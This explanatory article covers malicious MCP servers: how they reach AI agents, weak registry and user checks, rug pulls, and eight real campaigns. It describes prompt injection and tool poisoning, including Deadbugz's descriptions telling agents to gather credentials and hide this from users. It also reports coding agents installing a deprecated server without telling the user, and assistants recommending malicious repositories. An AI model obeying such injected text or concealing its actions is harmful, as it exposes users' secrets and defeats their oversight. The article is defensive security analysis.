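# Malicious MCP servers: how they attack AI agents and why scanners miss them

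## What is an MCP server, and who is the attacker?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. These applications, called hosts, include the chat program Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor. A host connects to servers, which are programs, often small, that give the AI model access to things like a database, a calendar or an airline's timetable. Large companies publish some servers, but independent developers write most of them, and anyone can publish one. A malicious server is one whose developer intends it to do harm. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) sorts the attacks available to such a server into twelve categories, based on which part of the server carries the attack.

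Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024. Until then, a developer who wanted a model to use five services had to write five connectors, each with its own authentication and error handling. Plugin stores such as ChatGPT's removed some of that work but tied each plugin to a single platform (Hou, Zhao et al., 2025, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*). With MCP, a developer can write a server once and use it with many hosts. OpenAI and Google adopted the standard in 2025, and that December Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded under the Linux Foundation.

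A group of core maintainers now decides which proposals enter the specification. Versions are named by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. The Model Context Protocol blog gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next. The maintainers reported in their July announcement that the main development kits get close to half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### One request, from question to answer

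For example, a user who has already installed a travel server might ask a host for a flight from New York to Barcelona on 15 June. *Understanding MCP servers*, a page of the official Model Context Protocol documentation, gives a similar example. The third piece of software involved is the client, which runs inside the host and manages the connection to exactly one server, so a host with five servers runs five clients.

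The exchange can begin before the user types anything. The client requests the server's list of tools, which are functions in the server that the host can call at the model's request. The server returns an entry for each tool. The entry for flight search contains a name, a one-line description and an input format that requires a departure city, a destination and a date. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the host merges this list with those from all its other servers and makes the result available to the model.

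When the user asks the question, the model receives it along with the list of tools. It picks the flight-search tool based only on the tool's name, description and input format. The model cannot run the tool itself, so it writes a structured request containing the two cities and the date. The host intercepts this request, may ask the user to approve it, and passes it to the right client, which sends it to the server. The server runs the tool's code, which queries the airlines and returns the available flights as text. The host adds this text to the conversation. The model reads it and either calls another tool, for example to book a seat, or writes the answer.

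The documentation lists approval dialogs as one of several controls that an application can offer, so a user may not see one. The previous specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) required that users consent to all data access and operations, and left host developers to build the consent screens. No one compares the tool's description with its code at any point in the exchange.

The protocol aims to keep servers apart. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the current specification, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The travel server gets two cities and a date, and the rest stays with the host. This limits what a server receives, but whatever the server sends enters the same conversation as the user's words and the descriptions of every other server's tools.

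A server can also make two kinds of request in the middle of a call. It can use elicitation to ask the user a question, such as whether to accept a higher fare, and sampling to have the host's model write text for it at the user's expense. Elicitation remains in the protocol in a new form. The server returns a reply that marks the call as incomplete and contains its question, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. Sampling requests use the same mechanism for now, but the maintainers deprecated sampling in July 2026. New software should not adopt it, though it will keep working for at least twelve months from that date. Attacks that abuse sampling will therefore disappear as hosts drop support for it, but hosts that still support it remain vulnerable.

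### The six parts of a server

Zhao and colleagues divide a server into six parts. Every server needs metadata, configuration and initialization code to connect to a host. Which of the other parts it includes depends on its purpose.

| Part | What it contains | Compulsory? | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | The server's name, version and description | Yes | The user, in the documentation and the host's interface; the model, where the host passes it on |
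| Configuration | For a local server, the command that starts it, with its arguments and settings; for a remote one, its address | Yes | The user who copies it into the host's settings; after a one-click installation, possibly nobody |
| Initialization code | The code that starts the server, loads the software it needs and opens the connection | Yes | Nobody |
| Tools | Functions, each with its own metadata, code and return value | No | The model gets the metadata and the return value; nobody sees the code |
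| Resources | Data at an address, such as a file or a log | No | The user sees the names in many hosts; the model gets the content once someone or something selects it; nobody sees the code behind it |
| Prompt templates | Ready-made texts that a user can insert | No | The user sees the name and description; the model gets the finished text; nobody sees the code behind it |

"Nobody" is too strong, because many developers publish their source code and a careful user can read it before installing a local server. But once the server is running, neither the host nor the model inspects the code, and Zhao and colleagues describe the inside of a tool as opaque to both. "Metadata" also covers more than the first row suggests, including the names, descriptions and input formats of individual tools, resources and templates.

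The model decides when to call a tool, the application decides what to do with resources, and the user picks a prompt template. Some hosts also show the model the list of resources and let it choose. Tools give an attacker the most direct route because they need no human action beyond the original question, unless the host requires approval.

The table also shows how little any one party can check. The user sees a name and perhaps a short description. The model sees the full descriptions and results, which the user may never open. A local server can do the most direct damage through its code, which neither the user nor the model sees running.

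The July 2026 specification changed one of these parts slightly. Zhao and colleagues describe initialization as including a dialogue in which client and server agree on a protocol version and declare their features. The Agentic AI Foundation says this handshake was mandatory under the earlier rules, and the new version drops it. Servers still have start-up code, and on a local server it still runs in full before the user asks for anything.

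### Local and remote servers

A local server is a process that the host application starts on the user's machine. Unless someone confines it, it has the same rights as the host, which are usually the user's own, so it can open the user's documents and stored passwords and use the network. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that an attacker can run any command with the client's privileges, and that users cannot see which commands are running.

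One-click installation increases the risk. According to an official proposal to the Model Context Protocol, hosts with this feature could run commands from a server's configuration without the user ever reviewing them. The security guidance now requires these hosts to show the exact command in full and wait for approval. It recommends, but does not require, a sandbox, which is a closed-off environment with few rights. Approval is also a weak safeguard for users who cannot tell a dangerous command from a normal one, and Zhao and colleagues expect that many cannot.

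A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the host reaches it over the web. Its code cannot touch the user's files directly, but the operator receives everything the model sends to the tools and can change both the code and the tool descriptions at any time without the user doing anything. *Why MCP security is different*, an essay on a personal security blog, contrasts this with local servers, where a change has to arrive as a software update. Users then have a chance to review the change, though the essay concedes that few do. Zhao and colleagues point out that users don't always get that chance, because a server's launch configuration can tell the host to fetch the newest version at every start, which installs updates automatically.

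### Who attacks, and who is honest

In the threat model of Zhao and colleagues, the attacker is a developer who writes a server and publishes it on an open platform for others to install. The attacker controls all of the server's code and public documentation, including the configuration that users copy into their hosts. The attacker may aim to compromise the machine that runs the server, manipulate the model or deceive the user. The attacker never breaks the protocol and may even build the server with the official development kit, so the server would pass a check for conformance to the standard.

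In this threat model, the user acts in good faith, the host and its client work correctly, and nobody has planted a backdoor in the model. These assumptions isolate what a malicious server can do alone. Zhao and colleagues don't follow them strictly, since a few of their attacks need a flaw in the host. In one, the server supplies a harmful address in its authorization data, and the attack works only if the host fails to check it. In another, the server sends an image that exploits a bug in the host's decoder.

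*From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assumes much the same attacker but counts fewer things as an attack. It includes only concrete damage to a system, such as stolen data or an installed backdoor, and excludes misinformation. It also excludes prompt templates, because a user or a host has to select one, and focuses on attacks that need no human step after the user's first question. Success rates from the two studies therefore measure somewhat different things. Neither threat model covers an outsider who hides instructions in a web page that an honest server then fetches, though the language model that receives the page is in much the same position as one connected to a malicious server.

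Both studies are about malicious servers, whose developers intend harm, while vulnerable servers contain an accidental flaw that a third party may exploit. The developer's intent is not always clear from the code. For example, a careless developer could mistakenly let a local server accept connections from the whole network instead of only from the host, and anyone on that network could then reach the user's files through it. Zhao and colleagues list the same setup among their attacks, for cases where the developer does it on purpose. They also observe that many well-meant servers come with launch instructions that carry security risks. The damage to the user may be identical in either case. Malicious servers are hard to pick out because a rule strict enough to catch the deliberate setup will also catch the accidental one.

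### How a malicious server differs from a malicious package

Software developers have long faced a similar threat. Public collections such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python) let anyone upload a package of code, and attackers upload harmful ones. A malicious MCP server can spread in the same way, but the difference is that a language model reads part of it.

Language models take in instructions and information through the same channel, as text, and do not reliably keep the two apart. Prompt injection exploits this: it is text in outside material that a model follows as if the user had given the instruction. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a user asks for a flight, the booking tool duly reserves one, and the text it returns directs the model to book a particular hotel too, which the user never requested. When the injected text sits in a tool's metadata instead of its results,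 the name for it is tool poisoning. The model can then come under its influence before it has called any tool, since it reads the descriptions in order to choose among them. (Usage varies; Huang and colleagues apply the term to manipulated tool implementations.)

Huang and colleagues draw four contrasts between malicious servers and ordinary malicious packages. The main one is that a package does harm by executing code, while a server can also inject instructions. An attack can combine the two. For example, a tool's description can get the model to pass it a document, which the tool's code then sends to the attacker. Someone who inspects only the text or only the code will miss half of such an attack.

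An MCP server's descriptions and outputs become part of what the model reasons from, and they influence which tool it picks, what input it gives and what it does next. A software package's README, by contrast, informs people and hardly affects how the program runs. This difference has shrunk, because a coding agent that installs a package may well read the README too.

MCP also differs from a package in what determines the order of events. A package's developer fixes the sequence of steps in the code, where an analyst can trace it, whereas in MCP the model decides which tools to call while it works. The description of one tool may lead the model to call another tool, whose code does the damage. No line of code links the two, so an analyst who traces function calls will not find the connection.

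A server can also cause a compromise without containing any malicious code, which is a problem for anyone who relies on reading code to find attacks. Many hosts have built-in tools for reading files and running commands, and text from a server can steer the model into misusing them. Huang and colleagues call such a server a catalyst of the attack, not its executor. Using a remote server therefore gives only partial protection, because although the server's code never runs on the user's machine, the host's code does, and the host has access to the files.

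## How does a malicious server get into someone's agent?

A malicious server can do nothing until a host runs it or connects to it, and usually that takes a decision by the user. Zhao and colleagues describe the route in four steps:

1. The attacker writes a working server and hides the harmful part in its start-up code, tools, resources or prompt templates.
2. The attacker publishes it on a public platform under an appealing name, with a persuasive description and a block of configuration text.
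3. A user who wants what the server offers copies that block into the host's settings.
4. When the host next starts, it downloads the server and runs it.

The configuration block is only a few lines long. For a local server, it often calls npx or uvx, launchers that download a package from npm or PyPI and start it with a single command, so the user never handles a program file or clicks through an installer. For a remote server, the block contains a web address. Most hosts start every local server in their settings each time they open, without prompting the user again, so a server added once can keep running for months.

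A server's name is most of what a user sees before choosing it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, PayPal's real server is called "paypal-mcp-server" and the attacker's is called "official-paypal-server". They use the example to show how a language model could choose the wrong server, but a person skimming a list could make the same mistake.

*Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this route on real platforms and real users a few months before Zhao and colleagues' study, which used neither. The *Beyond the Protocol* results depend heavily on what the platforms check.

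### What registries check

The MCP project opened an official registry in September 2025. It stores descriptions of servers and pointers to them, while the code stays on npm, PyPI, Docker Hub or the operator's own machines. Model Context Protocol (2025) described it at launch as a central source of self-reported information that marketplaces would use to build lists for their own users. The registry was still in preview in July 2026.

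The MCP Registry mainly checks publishers' identities. Each server's name begins with a GitHub account or a web domain, and the publisher has to prove control of it, according to *The MCP Registry*, a page of Model Context Protocol's registry documentation. The registry also verifies that the publisher owns the package behind the listing, according to Model Context Protocol's guide to package types. These checks would stop a stranger from publishing under PayPal's domain, but not from registering a similar domain or a new GitHub account and publishing under that.

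The MCP Registry does not scan code. It leaves that to the package registries upstream and to the marketplaces downstream that copy its listings. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* says consumers should "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't function, but they leave up servers with security vulnerabilities. When they remove a server, they mark its entry as deleted, but its metadata normally stays available. Each marketplace then decides whether to drop the server from its own list, and users who have already installed the server still have it.

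This arrangement works only if someone downstream checks the servers. In June 2025 Song and colleagues tested three of the largest marketplaces, Smithery (over 7,000 servers at the time), MCP.so (over 13,000) and Glama (over 5,000). None of them hosted the code, and developers submitted little more than a name and the address of a GitHub repository. Smithery marked servers that automated tools had inspected, Glama gave every server a security label, and MCP.so showed no label.

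The researchers built a weather server whose one tool quietly called a second, suspicious function. The project's documentation said that the server simulated malicious behaviour and explained how. All three marketplaces accepted it without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use". The suspicious function contained no harmful operations, so a scanner that looked only for harmful code would have correctly found none. The test does show that no reviewer, human or automatic, acted on the disclosure in the documentation. The test used a single server, which the researchers took down afterwards.

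A larger trial in April 2026 had a similar result. The security company OX Security submitted a malicious test server to eleven registries and got it into nine, as it reports in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*. Only GitHub's managed registry blocked the submission, according to the company's summary of the research.

Some catalogues review the servers they list. Anthropic reviews submissions to its own directories for safety, security and compatibility, both initially and on an ongoing basis. Stacklok, which maintains the ToolHive registry, combines automated checks with manual review and separates verified servers from experimental or community ones. However, an attacker who can't get into a reviewed catalogue can publish elsewhere.

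In October 2026 OX Security published a study of what the open registries contain. Its research team collected 15,465 listings from five registries, reduced them to 5,095 unique hostnames and examined where each one led, according to *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article the team's leader contributed to The Hacker News.

- 15.6% of the hostnames, or about 800, led to machines outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia.
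- 0.45%, or about 23, passed through consumer tunnelling services, which make a program on a personal computer reachable from the internet.
- 2.3%, or nearly 120, no longer led anywhere. Six of these were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year.

Most of this is not evidence of attacks. A server in Germany counts as foreign in the first figure, and a hobbyist has ordinary reasons to run a server from home. Only six domains had expired, but an attacker who registered one would not need to publish a server or persuade anyone to use it. The attacker would take over an established server's identity and receive requests from every agent still configured to use it.

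OX, which sells security products, goes too far when its article describes the marketplaces as having no review at all. GitHub blocked the submission in OX's own trial in April. But the article's point about remote servers holds even for careful registries. The operator of a remote server can run code that differs entirely from the public repository, so a reviewer who reads the repository sees only what the developer chose to show.

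### Whether users notice

If the platforms let a malicious server through, the user is the next check. Song and colleagues built an imitation marketplace and recruited 20 people, mostly developers, researchers and students, of whom 18 already knew something about MCP. The site offered 13 servers with descriptions, source code and installation instructions. Four of the servers were malicious. (The paper's introduction counts 12 servers in all.)

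The participants first chose servers for a travel-planning agent, without any warning. They picked about three each, and 15 of the 20 participants chose at least one malicious server. Three servers picked at random from the 13 would include a malicious one about 71% of the time, so the participants did no better than chance. The comparison is rough because they were choosing servers to suit the task, but there is no sign that caution influenced their choices. One participant told the researchers that function had mattered more.

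The researchers then told the participants that four servers were malicious and asked them to identify which ones. One person found all four, eight found none, and the average was just over one. The six participants who worked in security averaged about two, though one of them found none, and the other 14 averaged fewer than one. Fourteen of the 20 relied mainly on reading the source code, looking for file access, outside connections and obfuscation. This is a sensible way to look for ordinary malware, but it misses instructions hidden in a tool's description.

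In the last task, the participants learned which servers were malicious and had to explain how each one attacked. Nobody explained all four correctly, and only one person explained the rug pull, in which a server is harmless when the user approves it but becomes harmful in a later version.

Twenty people recruited through universities and personal contacts are not enough to give a reliable rate for users in general. Typical users would probably do worse, because most people who install servers know less about software than these participants did. The participants also had the source code and, in the second task, a warning that few users ever get.

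The interviews suggest that approval dialogs do not make up for this. Nine participants admitted that they stopped reading warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses, and five routinely let their host run tools without asking. An agent on a complex task may call dozens of tools within minutes, so reading every dialog takes a lot of time.

At least 14 participants said that star ratings, verified icons and similar marks made them more trusting. However, GitHub stars are weak evidence of good code. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the official registry for security weaknesses and found almost no correlation between a server's stars and its number of findings. The most popular tenth did somewhat better, with serious findings in 7.5% of servers against 11.1% overall. The scanner matched patterns in the code,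 and only 56% of the findings that Kraishan checked by hand were real. It also looked mainly for careless mistakes, so the result does not show whether malicious servers attract stars.

### Servers that change after approval

Inspecting a server tells a user only about the version they inspected. Song and colleagues point out that MCP does not forbid developers from changing tool descriptions later. In a rug pull, an attacker exploits this by publishing a useful server, waiting until people have installed it, and then releasing a harmful version.

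A launch configuration can turn on automatic updates, which deliver the new version. Song and colleagues consider servers started through npx and uvx especially exposed, because these launchers can download a fresh copy of a package, run it and then delete it. The server's name in the user's settings file stays the same.

The obvious defence is to pin the server by naming one exact version in the launch configuration, but this can leave its dependencies, the other packages it needs to run, free to change. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports tests by the network-security company Corelight in which one pinned server on an administrator's workstation ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although nobody had touched its configuration. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed version, including a cryptography library and the MCP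 development kit.

The cause was the way the launcher, uvx, installs software. One community server came with a lock file, which fixes every dependency to an exact version and records a fingerprint of its contents, but uvx ignored the file and used the package's looser list of declared dependencies. Whenever it rebuilt the server's environment, it took whatever versions PyPI offered at that moment. Most starts reused a stored environment, but Corelight found 19 builds of a single release in the store, roughly one every two days. Since a hijacked package may be online for only minutes or hours, each rebuild is another chance to install one.

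In 2026, attackers put credential-stealing malware into releases of the popular package litellm after an access token leaked, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* is a first-hand account of how uvx downloaded one of these releases onto a developer's machine while starting a server. In this case attackers had hijacked a dependency, but a malicious developer can also add a harmful one deliberately. Song and colleagues describe updating a dependency as a common way to carry out a rug pull, and the server's own code still looks clean afterward.

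Corelight also examined the recommended installation instructions for 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, following the instructions would fetch dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at every new installation or image build. The sample is small and not random, but users have good reason to follow recommended instructions.

Freezing the whole installation did work. Corelight pinned five servers to a specific commit, installed each one once from its lock file, started it directly without the launcher and turned off update checks. The servers started 457 times over two weeks, and their installed packages never changed. But in one server, 40 packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those affected security. Someone who freezes a server to keep out malicious updates must also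 watch for updates that fix vulnerabilities.

Users can't freeze the code on a remote server, because the operator controls it. Kraishan's census of the whole official registry in August 2026, which covers 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, gives some idea of how much servers change, at least in what they advertise. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% changed their description, packages or remote address at some point. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, which Kraishan defines as every identifier staying the same while the meaning or destination changes.

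Kraishan found silent changes in 36.4% of these servers, but that count includes every rewritten description, even a corrected typing error. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, which looks more like developers tidying up a new listing than attackers waiting for victims.

A change to a server's remote address is more worrying. Kraishan found 370 servers, or 4.2% of those with several versions, that kept their name in the registry but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan does not claim that any of these moves were malicious and expects that most were routine migrations. But neither the registry nor a host application can distinguish a migration from a takeover, and the protocol does not notify users who have already installed the server.

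The census understates the problem in another respect, because the official registry does not record tool definitions. A developer can therefore rewrite a tool's description without leaving a trace there. Kraishan recommends that the registry keep versions of these definitions and require the user's renewed consent for a change of host.

### When a coding agent chooses the server

In the four steps at the start of this section, a person picks the server, but coding agents increasingly do this instead. A developer tells the agent to set up a GitHub server, and the agent chooses a package and installs it. The attractive listing may then not matter, because the agent can supply a package name from memory.

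An agent's memory of MCP servers may be out of date. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports research by Glow Labs, which read transcripts of real coding sessions and found agents installing or suggesting abandoned servers. Glow Labs calls this pattern MCPhantom. In one case, the agent skipped the server GitHub maintains and chose an old demonstration server from Anthropic, whose archived repository has a notice that it will get no security updates. The pattern appeared in Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI and other products, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

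In 98% of the sessions studied, the agent appears to have taken the package's name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an abandoned server came up, so the 98% describes where the bad choices came from, not how often agents make them. The abandoned packages are still in wide use, with more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025. That number includes downloads that no agent chose, and a launcher can download the same package many times for one user.

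These servers are not malicious, but Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in them. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser, where injected text can make the agent run any command on the user's machine. Nobody has yet seen an attacker exploit these flaws. The litellm attackers gained control of a package that people use. Someone who did the same with a package that models remember could reach new machines without advertising anything.

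Having the agent look up the package first does not solve the problem. In one session, the agent checked npm, saw that the package was deprecated, installed it anyway and never told the user. Security software is also unlikely to block the installation, because a trusted program installing a public package looks routine, and a server started through npx does not appear in the project's list of dependencies.

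Nadav Claude Cohen, a vulnerability researcher at Glow, told Zorz that the makers of coding agents could refuse deprecated servers or warn about them, including those already installed. Cohen said this works only if every maker does it. Model developers could update the information in their models, but Cohen thinks this is too expensive to be likely. The package owners could repair the flaws, which Cohen considers the only fix that protects people who keep using the servers. The maintainers of the demonstration servers replied that they archived the servers in May 2025 and will not fix them. They said they would look at marking the browser package as deprecated on npm, but npx still installs deprecated packages.

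## Which malicious MCP servers have been found in real use?

Between September 2025 and December 2026, security companies described at least eight campaigns that used an MCP server, or the promise of one, to attack the people who installed it. Six used ordinary malware that did its harm once the victim ran it, without needing to fool a language model. One manipulated the model, and one seems to have combined the two methods.

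Most of the companies that found these attacks sell products to stop them. Their technical findings are fairly easy to check, because other researchers can examine the same packages. Their estimates of how many people an attack reached deserve less trust, and there are almost no counts of actual victims.

### An early survey

The search for malicious servers began before anyone had confirmed one. In June 2025, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal published *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers*. A VirusTotal researcher collected GitHub projects that matched MCP keywords, then scored their files to separate real servers from projects that only mentioned the protocol. This left 17,845 likely servers. A tool built on Google's Gemini model then analyzed each project as a whole.

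The researcher first asked the tool to list vulnerabilities, but it reported so many that he stopped after a few hundred projects. He then asked it to look only for signs of malice, and it flagged 1,408 projects, or 7.9%.

That percentage is a poor measure of how common malicious servers were. The researcher checked flagged projects by hand and found that they included demonstrations by security researchers and beginners' examples without basic protections. The tool often classified serious mistakes as intentional. VirusTotal did not give a number of confirmed attacks. A later academic scan of 1,672 servers found only two malicious ones.

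AI reviewers also over-report accidental flaws. *Hunt Them All*, a study by Oliveira and Fiser for the security company Trend Micro, examined more than 19,000 server repositories and found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable.

### Working packages with a backdoor

The first malicious MCP server that researchers reported in real use, postmark-mcp, stole email. Someone had copied the code from the GitHub repository of Postmark, a service that companies use to send email to their customers, and uploaded it to npm. Postmark says it had never published its own server there. Version 1.0.16 of the copy added one line that put a hidden recipient on every outgoing message. The security company Koi reported the change in September 2025 after its software flagged it.

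Normal use triggered the theft. The model called the email tool with a recipient and message text, and the server's code then added the blind copy. An approval dialog would have shown only the model's request, and the model received an ordinary success message, so neither the user nor the model could see that password resets, invoices and internal memos were also going to a stranger.

The publisher uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, according to The Hacker News (2025), and iTnews' *First malicious MCP server for AI found* gives the same interval. All 15 harmless versions therefore came out within about two days. These dates do not support Koi's description of a tool that worked flawlessly for 15 versions and became part of developers' daily routine, or its warning of emails leaking for months. The attack was a rug pull in form, but users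 had hardly any time to build trust in the package, and Postmark's name probably attracted them more than the package's clean history did.

Koi also produced the best-known estimate of the damage, 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, counted each of the resulting 300 as an organization, and assumed that each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Only the download figure was measured, and The Hacker News put total downloads at 1,643.

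The publisher did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. Installed copies would keep stealing emails until users uninstalled them.

Within a week Koi reported a second server, mcp-runcommand-server, which lets an assistant run commands on the user's machine. The first version, from 6 September, was harmless. The malicious update came on 30 September, after hundreds of installs. It opened two reverse shells, connections that let an attacker run commands on the victim's machine remotely. One opened during installation, so it affected even people who installed the package only to inspect it. The other opened whenever the server ran. According to Checkmarx's *NPM Malware Alert*, a Checkmarx researcher reported the package to npm on 1 October, and npm removed it.

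The same attacker had also used PyPI. In *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI*, Korolevski (2025), a researcher at the security company JFrog, identified three packages that connected to the same address and had 1,600 downloads in total. The packages opened the reverse shell before starting the server. Their documentation stated in Chinese that the program connects to a specified address when it starts. Korolevski suspects that the attacker disclosed the connection to make it look legitimate.

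These two attackers wrote fairly crude code. Koi's *GlassWorm Strikes Again* describes how a more capable group, GlassWorm, moved into MCP in March 2026 after five months of hiding malware in extensions for code editors. The group cloned a server for the web-crawling tool WaterCrawl and published five versions on npm in a single day, all malicious. The payload consisted of characters that editors and review tools display as blank space, so a developer who opened the file would have seen 26 lines of normal set-up code and then what looked like an empty piece of text.

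OSV's *MAL-2026-1930* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, confirms the finding with reports from Amazon's scanner and GitHub's advisory service. No public figure shows how many people installed the package.

### Cloned projects that install a password stealer

Other attackers copied whole projects on GitHub instead of using npm or PyPI. Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes one case. The original server, by the OpenAI engineer Tomek Korbak, lets an assistant read sleep and readiness data from the Oura Ring, a health tracker. The attackers created harmless copies under several GitHub accounts. About a month later, they used a new account to publish a copy containing malware. They listed the earlier accounts as its contributors and left Korbak out.

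Straiker, which sells security for AI agents, considers at least five of the accounts fake because they were new, behaved alike and were active at the same times. This is reasonable evidence of a coordinated network but weak evidence that any single account is fake, since real developers copy projects too.

The attackers then got the server listed in registries, including MCP Market. Its source code matched the original. The malware was in an extra file in the downloadable release, so a user who carefully read the repository would have found nothing wrong. When it ran, the malware created scheduled tasks that looked like parts of an audio driver. It then installed StealC, a commercial program that steals browser passwords, login sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys developers use to reach other machines. Straiker gave no number of victims and described the campaign as still active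 in February 2026.

A program called SmartLoader delivered the Oura malware and also appeared in a far larger operation. Island, which sells a secure browser to businesses, calls that operation FakeGit. Island's *AgentBaiting* (July 2026) counts about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories from about 6,600 profiles.

Most of FakeGit was unrelated to MCP. About 1,400 of the repositories had an AI theme. Over 800 posed as either MCP servers or skills, packaged instructions that teach an agent to do a task. Island does not say how many were servers, and its count of more than 600 listings in public registries, including Glama and MCP.so, also combines the two. The 14 million downloads in its summary come from about 200 repositories across the whole operation. None of the three examples it gives is an MCP server.

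Some packages advertised as MCP servers contained no server. Island analyzed one that was supposed to connect an assistant to the data platform Databricks through 263 tools. It contained only a launcher, a renamed script interpreter, and a script disguised as an icon file. Users who followed the instructions to download, unpack and run the package were infected with StealC.

AI assistants helped to spread it. Island's researchers asked three of them for free tools without supplying links. Gemini's first recommendation for a Walmart MCP server was a repository that contained SmartLoader. ChatGPT listed the same repository among three options and called it the best place to start. When asked for a skill for writing cinematic prompts, Claude Code recommended a harmless one but offered a malicious one as an alternative. It also repeated the attacker's installation steps, which included clicking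 past any security warning.

Island calls this AgentBaiting. In other runs, Claude Code noticed the suspicious contents and refused to recommend the repository. Island doesn't give the number of runs, so its tests show that assistants can make this mistake but not how often. The requests were also for free versions of rather obscure tools, for which an assistant may have few genuine projects to choose from.

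### Malware that runs before the first tool call

On 26 November 2026, the application-security company Apiiro reported an operation it named MIOU. The operation had 36 live repositories at the time, mostly trading bots and wallet tools, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026). Two were MCP servers advertised as tools for traders on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster to check their trading volume, points and eligibility for token giveaways.

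The attackers reached users by manipulating GitHub's search. Apiiro tried 54 searches that a developer might make, and a MIOU repository came first in 18 of them. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories it measured, 1,222 looked like they had been created as part of a batch. A bot had written nearly all of the 26,511 recorded code changes, which made the projects look busy.

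The user had to download one of the servers from GitHub and add it to the settings of a host such as Claude or Cursor. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes what followed in Apiiro's test on an isolated Windows machine:

1. The host started the server, and a hidden task began alongside the normal start-up code.
2. The server installed the packages it needed. About 18 seconds after the start, it fetched an encrypted payload and loaded it into memory.
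3. The payload ran a password stealer and put a second program on the disk, which watched the clipboard for cryptocurrency addresses.
4. When the user copied an address, this program replaced it with one of the attackers' own.

All of this could happen before the model called a tool, so even a user who read every approval request could not have stopped the malware. The code also came straight from GitHub, which scanners that monitor npm and PyPI do not cover.

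The 23 wallet addresses built into the clipboard program received about $49,900 between February and mid-November 2026. This is one of the few financial figures for any of these attacks, but it covers the whole operation, not just the two servers, and may not equal what victims lost. GitHub had removed 17 of the repositories by the day of Apiiro's report, but according to ThreatRoundup, the attackers were still adding new ones two days later.

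### Attacks aimed at the model

The SANDWORM_MODE worm installed a malicious MCP server that its victims had not chosen, whereas victims of the other campaigns had chosen a server or thought they had. The security company Socket first described the worm in February 2026. It spread through npm packages with names close to those of popular packages such as claude-code. Like earlier npm worms, it stole credentials and copied itself onward. Raj (2026), in *SANDWORM_MODE*, an analysis for the security company Endor Labs, writes that the worm was new in also installing a malicious MCP server on the victim's machine and registering it with coding assistants such as Cursor.

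The worm could already run code on the machine and stole credentials directly, so the server was probably there to influence the assistant. Registering a server lets an attacker put text in front of the model, and Raj describes this part of the attack as poisoning the victim's AI tools. Checking registries would not have protected anyone from this server, because it did not need to be listed in one.

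A campaign in August 2026 relied entirely on the model to carry out the attack. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a report for Pillar Security, describes a server called productivity-suite with two working tools, one for formatting text and one for summarizing it. The server counted each client's tool calls and changed the tool descriptions after the third, so a reviewer who tried each tool once would have seen nothing suspicious. The new descriptions directed the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and command history, and to hide this from the user.

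The attacker tried to spread the server through pull requests, which are proposed changes to other people's projects. On 10 August a single GitHub account submitted 23 of them in 74 minutes. Seventeen would have added the remote server to a project's MCP configuration, and anyone who used that configuration could have connected to it. When Fogel checked, 19 of the 23 had been closed without being accepted and four were still open.

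Nobody has reported a victim. The server may have been an experiment, since the account had also published its source code, including the malicious instructions, which someone intent on theft probably wouldn't do. But the server was online and would have sent its instructions to anyone who connected.

### How real attacks compare with laboratory ones

| Campaign | When the harmful part starts | Does the model have to follow injected text? | Could a tool approval prompt stop it? |
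|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | When the model sends an email | No | No, the prompt would not show the hidden recipient |
| mcp-runcommand-server and its PyPI relatives | At installation or at start-up | No | No |
| Oura clone | When the user runs the download | No | No |
| SANDWORM_MODE | When the worm runs | Not for the worm; probably for the planted server | Not the worm; possibly some of what the planted server led the agent to do |
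| GlassWorm's WaterCrawl clone | When the server runs | No | No |
| FakeGit | When the user runs the download | No | No |
| Deadbugz | After three tool calls | Yes | Possibly, if the user noticed a request to read a key file |
| MIOU | At start-up | No | No |

In six of these eight campaigns, even a model that perfectly resisted prompt injection would not have prevented the harm. This is a problem for research that treats injection as the main danger of malicious servers. Attackers had good reason to prefer ordinary code. A local server's code can read a password file every time, whereas injected text works only if the model follows it. Criminals also had the code already. StealC and SmartLoader are older than the campaigns that used them here, and their operators used MCP as a new way to present existing malware.

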